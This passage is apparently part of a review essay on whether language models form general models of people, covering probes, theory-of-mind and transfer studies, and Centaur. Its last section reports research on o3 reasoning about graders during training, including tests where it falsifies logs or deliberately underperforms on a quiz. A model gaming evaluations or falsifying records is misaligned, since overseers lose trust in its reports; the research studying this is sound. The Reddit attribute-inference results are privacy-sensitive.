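p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, B, D) · p(B, D | text)

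where the sum runs over all combinations of beliefs and desires. The last factor is an inference about the author from the text so far. Andreas claims that language models sometimes make partial, approximate inferences of this kind, and that the inferences affect what the models write next. One of his examples is a sentence that starts by giving the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has written about this, so to continue plausibly a model has to predict what else a person with such an odd belief would think.

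The opposing view is that a model trained only on text learns just surface statistics, such as which words tend to follow which, and that nothing in it corresponds to a writer's mind. Andreas acknowledges some evidence for this. He found that a version of GPT-3 continued a sentence in a way no author with coherent beliefs would. The sentence's narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and the model added that she always made it for the narrator as a child.

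Andreas used an invented encyclopedia to show that author modelling is at least possible. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe another, B, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with one author per article, and trained a small network to predict them without telling it who wrote what. The network's own articles fell into the same three types, in roughly equal numbers. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal activity at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the statements it produced were A-type.

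This experiment does not refute the surface view. If the two sets do not overlap, checking whether five statements all come from the same set also identifies the author about 98% of the time. It fails only when someone who believes everything happens to draw all five from one set. The network may have learned only to keep a tally of which sets the statements come from. The formula also gives the value of the best prediction but not how a network arrives at it. Still, the tally is already a rudimentary model of an author, because it is a variable that appears nowhere in the text and affects every later statement.

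Andreas also reviews experiments on real text. Radford and co-authors trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, and it developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing this unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and co-authors asked language models questions that people often answer wrongly online. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when a prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave facts about the questions. Andreas describes such findings as evidence of narrow slices of beliefs and desires, but accepts that a purely syntactic explanation might still be found.

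### Guessing who wrote a comment

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how much language models can infer about real people from their writing. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled the profiles by hand for eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. Nine off-the-shelf models then guessed these attributes from the comments. GPT-4, the most accurate, matched the label on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. Overall accuracy was 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 66% for the largest.

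Some of these inferences require little knowledge of how people think. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that they are in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. This inference requires a fact about roads and the assumption that people describe their own commutes, but no information about the commenter's beliefs or feelings.

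GPT-4 apparently also used less explicit clues, such as phrasing and context. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, dates, ages and other identifying details from the comments, and GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right. Removing these details cut accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9% on the labels that humans had found easiest to infer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. There were few labels in the hardest group.

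The accuracy figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers' conclusions about the commenters, not with what the commenters reported about themselves. If the readers and GPT-4 share a stereotype, such as which hobbies go with which sex, a guess based on it can count as correct even when it is wrong.

### Finding the user inside the model

Staab and colleagues told the models to guess, so their results do not show whether a model tracks such attributes in an ordinary conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for these attributes inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Then, for each category, they trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted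 sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity. The best probes identified the user's category in 94% to 98% of the conversations left out of training.

For these readings, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot started to state the user's age or another attribute, which practically prompts the model to give the answer. But other probes, trained on the model's activity at the end of the user's last message, still reached 91% to 96% accuracy.

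The researchers also tested whether the model used this information. While it was writing an answer, they changed its internal activity x to

x + 8v

where v is the direction given by a probe, for example towards "college education". For each attribute, they asked 30 questions and produced two answers to each, one with the activity pushed towards each of two contrasting categories. GPT-4 then had to say which answer belonged to which category. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4 succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions when the researchers used the better set of probes. Some changes were alarming. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

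In conversations with 19 real people, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the probe showed that this was because the model represented him as a woman.

Changing the single variable for socioeconomic status altered which flights the model described and, in one participant's conversation, shortened the holiday it had planned from ten days to eight. This is better evidence of shared causes than a high score on guessing attributes. But the variables are demographic categories, and changing one may bring in a whole stereotype, which would not help the model predict where somebody will look for a lost key. Cheng and colleagues found directions in newer models for assumptions such as that a user wants reassurance. These come closer to representing what people believe and want.

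### Predicting the results of experiments

A human model is more useful if it also predicts how people will respond to something new. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, assembled 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials and profiles of imaginary participants, and asked it to predict each participant's answers. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers in two conditions. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results cannot explain it. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using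 Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

Predictions can correlate highly with actual results and still have large errors. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, a model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 has a perfect correlation. GPT-4 also overestimated effects roughly twofold, the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary. Human forecasters overestimated them too, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz. Bickley also describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to discourage vaccination. A model that refuses to write such content could still help someone pick the most damaging message from a list, since this requires only predictions about people.

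The best evidence on current models comes from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave models without web access the public plans for economics studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. The table compares it with an older model and two simple rules on papers released since May 2026. The last column covers a smaller set of questions and subtracts the error that even a perfect forecast would have because trials measure effects imprecisely.

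| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

In the last column, Astra's error was 55% lower than the better simple rule's. Some of this skill may come from knowing about research rather than about people. A plan can reveal what its writers expect to find, and some plans include results from a pilot study. Vivalt also found that models forecast more accurately from longer plans. Ashokkumar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having GPT-4 predict participants' answers instead of the final result.

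Success also varies with the kind of effect. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy but had trouble with those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and co-authors repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, an apology might calm people after an accident but annoy them after a deliberate insult. The rule "apologies calm people" predicts the average effect, but predicting the difference requires some idea of why apologies work. The lower figure might therefore mean that GPT-4 relies on separate rules like this one, although interactions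 are also harder to detect reliably in people.

Models have been much less successful at predicting particular people. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a September 2026 study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to simulated social media posts. In the simplest version, the best models predicted whether someone would like or dislike a post with a balanced accuracy of about 65.5%, where guessing gives 50%, and longer profiles of the participants barely helped. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, likewise reports that "digital twins" do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they model. These failures do not mean that the models' knowledge of people is task-bound, since a model can predict how people respond on average even if it predicts individuals poorly.

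### The dispute over false beliefs

Theory of mind tests seem to address beliefs more directly. Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models false-belief tasks, some like the one about Sally's marble and others about a container with a misleading label. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 got 93% right in an early version of his study, comparable to nine-year-old children. Critics objected that the training data contained such tests, often with the answers. Kosinski later used 40 new tasks written by a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. He argued that either the models had acquired theory of mind or the tests do not measure it.

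Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label saying "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate, which is correct. But the answer hardly changed when it should have:

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
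|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count more than the average score. If a program answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but cannot multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that a test can be valid for people, because we know something about how they arrive at their answers, and still be poor evidence about a machine that may arrive at the same answers differently.

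In 2024, Strachan and co-authors compared models with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reported that the stronger commercial models scored at or sometimes above the human average on standard tests. Ullman's results therefore don't show what current models get wrong. He expected his results to become outdated, and compared testing each new model to filling a basin with holes in it.

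The dispute over what a high score means continued after those models. At a workshop in January 2026, the psychologist Geoff Bird urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, *ToM4AI 2026*, 2026). He argued that the core of theory of mind is generalising a person's traits from one context to another. The persuasion experiments by Moore and colleagues give another reason for caution, because o3 failed to discover a bot's knowledge and values through conversation.

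### Broad coverage and a single account of people

Together, these studies show that language models can predict many different things about people. A model could do this equally well with one general account of how people think or with enough separate rules. Pretraining could plausibly produce either, because a sufficiently large model has room for many rules, and human writing contains examples of most ordinary situations. Testing more attributes, experiments or false-belief stories mostly measures how many cases a model can predict, so it does not show whether the model uses a general account or separate rules.

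A better test would change one fact about a person and check whether every prediction that depends on it changes too. Ullman's study contains a small example. GPT-3.5 had to predict what Sam believed was in the bag, and also complete a sentence saying that she was delighted to have found the bag and loved eating something. In the original story, GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate for both answers. When the bag was transparent, it still predicted that Sam believed the bag held chocolate, but it gave popcorn a 58% probability as the food she loved. If one representation of Sam's belief had determined both answers, they should have agreed. An accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag" switched the second answer back to chocolate.

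Two answers from an obsolete model are weak evidence, but the method would work on current models. Researchers could combine it with Chen and colleagues' approach by altering a model's internal representation of a character's belief, then checking its predictions of what the character will say, where they will look and what will surprise them. If all three predictions changed to match the altered belief, that would be evidence of a common cause. The model would probably be using a narrower rule if only its prediction of where the character looks changed.

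### What the later training rewarded

A pretrained model may have learned about people before its developers train it on a particular task. Suppose the transistor laboratory starts with a chat model, trains it further on a simulator's scores, and then finds that it can use probes to predict a user's education from the model's activations. The simulator scores only circuits, so it cannot have rewarded the model for representing education. The model probably did so before this training began. Finding a general model of people in a trained system therefore does not show whether the system's latest training signal rewarded one.

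The laboratory would need at least two comparisons. It could probe the model before and after the additional training, and it could train a second copy on engineers' ratings of the same designs. If only the second copy became better at predicting the engineers, the ratings would be the likely reason. Finding no improvement would still be ambiguous, because the model might already know enough about engineers to get high ratings. Training could then reward it for using that knowledge without teaching it anything new. Christiano's reuse argument describes this situation, and anyone who measured only what the model had learned would miss it.

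Most of the evidence from real language models has the same problem. GPT-4 and LLaMa2Chat had both been trained further as assistants before researchers tested them, so we can't credit all their knowledge of people to text prediction. Andreas's encyclopedia network and the network trained on Amazon reviews learned only by predicting text, but they learned much simpler things about authors.

Pretraining text covers a wider range of situations than the earlier games and labelling tasks, and much of it is about people. This fits the expectations of both Shah and Garrabrant. Shah emphasised the content of the task, and Garrabrant emphasised the range of inputs. It does not show which matters more, because ordinary human writing varies both at once. A cleaner experiment would pretrain two networks from scratch on equal amounts of text, one on many kinds of technical writing and the other on a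 single kind of social writing, such as letters to an advice column. If content matters more, the advice-column network should be better at predicting people in situations neither has seen.

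## Transfer tests

A transfer test checks whether what a system learned on one task improves its performance on a different one. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which of two replies to a complaint its annotators will prefer. If the model learns something general about people, such as that they resent being blamed, the training should also improve its predictions about other people, other situations and other kinds of judgement. If it learns only that these annotators like replies that open with an apology, the improvement should disappear as the test tasks become less like the original.

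### Steps and controls

Each row of this table moves further from the complaints task and adds a check against a misleading result.

| What is new | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Other complaints, same annotators | Remove near-copies of the training items |
| People | Other annotators | Hold out everything from each new person, as Geva and colleagues did |
| Format | Scores from 1 to 10 instead of a choice between two replies | See whether the model can use the format for questions that have nothing to do with people |
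| Task | Predicting which apology will end a quarrel | Look for a surface clue that works on both tasks |
| Domain | Predicting how people will divide money in a game | Train a copy for as long on material that is not about people |

Every row also requires a comparison with the same model before training, because a pretrained model can already predict a lot about people. The relevant quantity is the gain on the new task:

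transfer gain = score after training − score before training

The score before training depends on the prompt. Many models answer better when told to reason step by step, and training often leads them to do this without being told. If only the trained model reasons first, knowledge that the model already had will look like a result of the training.

### Training on stories about beliefs

Researchers can also train models on the theory of mind tests they use to evaluate pretrained models. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three such datasets. HiToM has stories built from templates, in which characters enter rooms, move objects and leave. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories generated by a program that searches for ones language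 models find difficult.

The researchers trained seven copies of the model, one for each possible mix of the datasets, using 900 questions from each dataset in the mix. They used reinforcement learning, with a program that gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 points for correct formatting. They then tested the copies on OpenToM, a fourth dataset, and on a new kind of question about the FANToM conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

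| Model | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (never in training) | FANToM lists (never in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 40.6 | 20.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| Untrained, step-by-step prompt | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Trained on HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| Trained on FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| Trained on ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
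| Trained on all three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on HiToM raised accuracy on HiToM by 38.5 points over the step-by-step baseline, but raised accuracy on OpenToM by only 0.7. Across all seven training mixes, OpenToM scores stayed between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training on one dataset did not help with the others, and sometimes it hurt. As training went on, accuracy kept rising on the datasets in the mix and stayed flat on the rest.

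On the list questions, the model trained on HiToM appears to gain 16 points over the untrained model with the plain prompt, but nearly all of this gain disappears when the untrained model also reasons step by step. With 600 questions, each OpenToM score has a sampling error of about two points, so the researchers could have missed a small amount of transfer.

The result on the list questions is probably the most telling. In training, the model learned to judge correctly whether a character held a false belief more than 90% of the time. The list questions use the same kind of conversation but ask which characters know a certain fact or could answer a certain question. A model that kept track of what each character knew could use that record for both tasks, yet training on FANToM alone lowered the list score by about 2 points.

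### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

HiToM questions differ in how many beliefs they nest. "Where does Ann think the ball is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the ball is?" is a second-order one. Sarangi and Salam trained more copies on particular orders and tested them on all four orders.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
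|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The untrained model generally did worse on questions with more nesting, as people do. After training on first- to third-order questions, it did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on, and worst on first-order ones. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it was using some pattern in the templates that becomes more useful at higher orders, though they do not identify the pattern.

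A simplified story shows how such a pattern could arise. Five people watch an object and leave the room one at a time, and the object may move between departures. A fourth-order question names four of them. The correct answer is wherever the object was when the first of those four left, because that person missed every later move. A much cruder rule ignores the names and always gives the object's position when the first of all five people left. That person is among the four named in 4 out of 5 questions, so the rule is right at least 80% of the time. The minimum is 60% for third-order questions, 40% for second-order and 20% for first-order.

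The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%, a similar rise. This shows that success on fourth-order questions need not involve reasoning about nested beliefs. It does not prove that the model used the crude rule, since real HiToM stories can involve several rooms and characters who tell each other things.

### The study that found transfer

Three months earlier, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, had reported a more encouraging result. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and from stories generated in the style of HiToM. They left out fourth-order questions and tested the models on those, on a dataset called ToMi, and on ExploreToM stories rewritten as natural prose. These are the results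 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Sarangi and Salam also used:

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-order questions | 28.8% | 82.8% |
| ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| ExploreToM, rewritten | 45.4% | 74.8% |

Model size cannot explain why the two studies reached different conclusions, because both include the same model. The amount of training data is also an unlikely explanation, because this model still scored 76.9% on ToMi when Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with only 800 examples.

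The baselines may account for part of the difference. Both studies prompted the untrained models to reason step by step, but Lu and colleagues report some strange starting scores. On ExploreToM, the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.5%, while an untrained 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs scored 37.3%. "Yes" is the correct answer to 22% of ExploreToM questions and "no" to 4%, so a model's answering habits can affect its score a lot. Training may have raised scores partly by correcting such habits.

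Most of the remaining difference between the two studies probably comes from how closely their tests resemble the training stories. Both find that training on lower orders produces high scores on fourth-order questions, but they disagree about what this means. ToMi was new to the models, but its stories are generated by a script and closely resemble HiToM's: people enter a hall, somebody moves the jeans to a treasure chest, and somebody leaves. A rule about who was present for the last move would work in both. The rewritten ExploreToM stories change the prose but keep the underlying plots. OpenToM has longer narratives written by a language model, and some of its questions need a further inference, such as whether a character would think that a container had become fuller. If so, training taught the models something that works for stories built in a similar way but not for others. Running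 each study's trained models on the other's tests would test this explanation.

Lu and colleagues doubt that their tests require reasoning about beliefs. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 88% less before answering, while its HiToM accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. In one example, the smallest model gave the same answer as the largest, but its entire reasoning was the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't train a model to write out reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

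The long-input 7-billion-parameter model did seem to learn a usable procedure. Lu and colleagues deleted the conclusions from its written reasoning on fourth-order questions and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whose accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. So the reasoning contained information about the characters' beliefs, although the procedure may apply only to stories about moved objects.

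These experiments are evidence that training on a task about people does not always reward a general model of them. All the datasets are about what people know and believe, so they would fall near the human-modelling end of Shah's spectrum. Yet the training seems to have rewarded something narrower, because simpler rules were enough to get the answers right. Training on three datasets instead of one did not help on OpenToM either, perhaps because three sets of false-belief questions are still a narrow range.

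### Centaur and its held-out tests

A much broader training signal comes from psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the resulting model Centaur.

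Binz and colleagues scored predictions of each choice with the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining, using natural logarithms, so lower is better. An average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.58 to 56%. They tested Centaur at increasing distances from its training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialist psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
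| New people in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar kind of task with a changed structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. In the third test, people chose between three options whose rewards they had to discover, whereas the closest training experiment had two. The comparison with Llama matters most for transfer because it shows what the fine-tuning added. In the second and third tests, the specialist models were fitted to data from other experiments, and a poor score there partly reflects how rigid they are.

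Fine-tuning improved every prediction, but the logical reasoning result is less impressive than it looks. The problems were based on the LSAT, an American law school admission test whose questions usually have five options. If the study kept all five, a model that gave each option a probability of 20% would score ln 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Centaur could then have improved on Llama just by making less confident predictions, which requires no knowledge of how people reason.

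Another test used an artificial agent as a control, which transfer studies rarely do. In an earlier experiment, participants had guessed the choices made in economic games by either people or an artificial agent with matched statistics, and they had found the agent harder to guess. When Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the same task, it correctly guessed 64% of the human choices and 35% of the agent's. A model that had only become better at continuing any sequence of choices should not show such a gap.

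### Does Centaur use the task?

People's choices are often predictable from their earlier choices. Suppose someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time in a task with two options. A program that knows only this scores

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

whereas guessing scores 0.69. The program needs no information about the task or about what the person wants. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities of this kind. They found that it could beat specialist models even without a description of any task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when it could not see earlier choices.

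Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the input for the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted, and on two when everything except the choices was deleted. In a third version, the instructions told the participant always to press J. Centaur did not always predict J, and it still beat the specialist models on all four.

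The third version is weak evidence against Centaur, because the rest of the text recorded a participant who often pressed other keys. A good predictor should have predicted that this person would not follow the instruction. Liu and Ding also report that every change made Centaur's predictions significantly worse, so the model was using the deleted information, even though it could do fairly well without it.

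Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more thorough version of this test on fourteen models they had trained on Psych-101. They kept the layout of the text but replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and left them predicting worse than chance. A model that relied only on earlier choices would have been largely unaffected. The drop may exaggerate how much the details matter, though. A model without useful information should score at chance, so the below-chance scores suggest that the unfamiliar placeholders also distorted the models' predictions.

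### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole session

A model can predict people's next choices well without capturing how people make them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines that pay out 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 rounds the odds swap, and people notice within a few rounds and change machines. A program that predicts that players will repeat their last choice is right nearly every time, but if it plays the game itself, it never changes machines.

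When Centaur played, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout. Llama, which had predicted choices less accurately, adapted more like a player should. In this task, Namazova and colleagues measured prediction against choices generated by a standard learning model, not by people. They used human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur, which was not trained on this test, made more errors than people do, and a specialist model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

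Binz and colleagues also had Centaur produce whole sessions, and reported that its exploration in one two-option task resembled people's. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices left. Both findings may be correct, because Binz's team measured total reward and a fitted exploration score, while Namazova's measured the share of best choices. Critics told Science (2025) that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and respond faster than any person.

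*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection, that Centaur has only ever had one task, because in each of the 160 experiments it continues a story about someone in an experiment. This is true of the input and output, but it doesn't settle whether Centaur's model of people is task-bound, because a system that could continue stories about any situation would be making predictions about people in all of those situations. The objection is still a useful warning against counting 160 experiments as 160 different tasks when the text has the same layout in all of them.

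### Newer tests at a greater distance

Oh and Gobet's models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Size hardly mattered for new people in the Psych-101 experiments. The eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and a reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 0.524. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better.

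Much of this advantage came from pretraining. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model ten times the size of another predicted the familiar experiments better by 0.062 and the new ones by 0.118. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 0.014 on the familiar experiments but was still 0.104 on the new ones. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the small models what people do in the 160 familiar experiments, but not whatever the larger models use to predict people elsewhere. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on the familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones.

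In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) used tasks further from the training data, taken from nine published studies in which programmers had to say what code would print, rate its readability or find its errors. Centaur predicted the programmers' answers more accurately than Llama did. It also relied less on earlier trials and answers and gained more from information about the task, so general response habits are unlikely to explain the improvement.

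This is the best evidence so far that training on human choices in one set of tasks can improve predictions in a distant one. But Lehmen and colleagues used the same text layout as Psych-101, which Centaur had been trained on and Llama had not. A useful control would be to fine-tune another copy of Llama on the Psych-101 text with the human choices replaced by those of simple programs. If that copy predicted programmers as well as Centaur did, Centaur's improvement over Llama would owe little to training on human choices.

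These studies also do not test the range of inputs separately. Oh and Gobet varied the amount of training data but kept all 160 experiments in every version. Each doubling of the data helped less than the one before, so more participants in the same experiments would probably add little. To test the range, researchers could train models on the same number of choices drawn from 10, 40 or 160 experiments.

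### What a pass or a failure shows

A pass should usually be stronger evidence for a general human model when the test is far from the training task, while a failure should be stronger evidence against one when the test is near. Suppose a system with a general model would pass a near test 95% of the time, and one with a task-bound model would pass 60% of the time. Passing multiplies the odds that the model is general by 95/60, or about 1.6, and failing divides them by 8. On a distant test, the general system might pass 60% of the time and the task-bound one 5%. Passing then multiplies the odds by 12, but failing cuts them by only a little more than half. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold widely.

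By this standard, the high scores on fourth-order questions are weak evidence of a general model, because a task-bound model could easily achieve them. The failure on FANToM's list questions is more serious than the one on OpenToM, because those questions are so close to the training task. Centaur's success with programmers is stronger evidence than its success with magic carpets.

Even if a system passes a transfer test far from its training task, its general model of people may come from pretraining, as in Christiano's reuse argument. One way to check is to give the same training to a network without pretraining. If that network learns the training task but shows no transfer, the first system's general model probably came from its pretraining text.

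A failed transfer test can also mislead, because training can hide an ability. After supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 belief questions, the models that Lu and colleagues tested scored close to zero on school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model had scored 92% before the fine-tuning. The training probably taught it to answer immediately without working through the problem, rather than erasing its arithmetic. Researchers can check for a hidden ability by giving the trained and untrained models a few examples of the new task. If the trained model then improves faster, it had learned something useful that the first test missed.

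Transfer tests also prompt a system to make predictions about people, so they can't show whether it makes such predictions unprompted. To find out, researchers have to change something the system believes about a person or grader and see whether its behaviour on an ordinary task changes.

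## Studies of frontier training runs: models that reason about their graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether a model thinks about its grader unprompted. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the model attempts a problem, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could earn high scores by solving the problems without thinking about the grader.

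### Metagaming during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined what o3 wrote during part of its training. This part aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a language model, it means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story. For example, a model fixing a bug metagames if it wonders which hidden tests will run after it submits its code. This counts as metagaming even if the guess is wrong or the model never decides whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

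A monitor flagged metagaming in the model's reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also used a narrower measure, counting remarks that someone was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. On alignment tests, the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although this stage didn't include those tests. On difficult engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general increased on both kinds of task.

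The researchers then examined five alignment tests. In one, the model fills in a private survey that helps decide what it will be allowed to do later, then must send a copy to a safety board that rejects power-seeking answers. In another, it has recorded values above a required limit and can falsify the logs to avoid a penalty. The others are an unsolvable programming task, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a quiz on which a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model.

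In the quiz, reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the normal version, which gives the model a reason to fail on purpose. A score above a threshold blocks its deployment in that version, while a score below the threshold blocks it in the other. Both versions make clear that the quiz is an evaluation, so training did not simply make o3 mention evaluations more often whenever a prompt brought them up. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase either, because metagaming rose steadily in the log task while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

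According to a footnote in the version OpenAI published, o3 did not get significantly better during this period at telling real transcripts from tests when researchers asked it to. Training may therefore have made the model more inclined to think about tests without making it better at recognising them, which would fit Christiano's reuse argument.

Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the last of these checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and the o3 that OpenAI released, metagaming in the log task fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the quiz, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

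Metagaming was very rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The samples come from different models, so these rates are not comparable with each other or with o3's. But metagaming is probably rarer in ordinary use than in the alignment tests, since those tests put a model in situations where what an overseer can see matters a great deal.

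### Two copies with opposite beliefs

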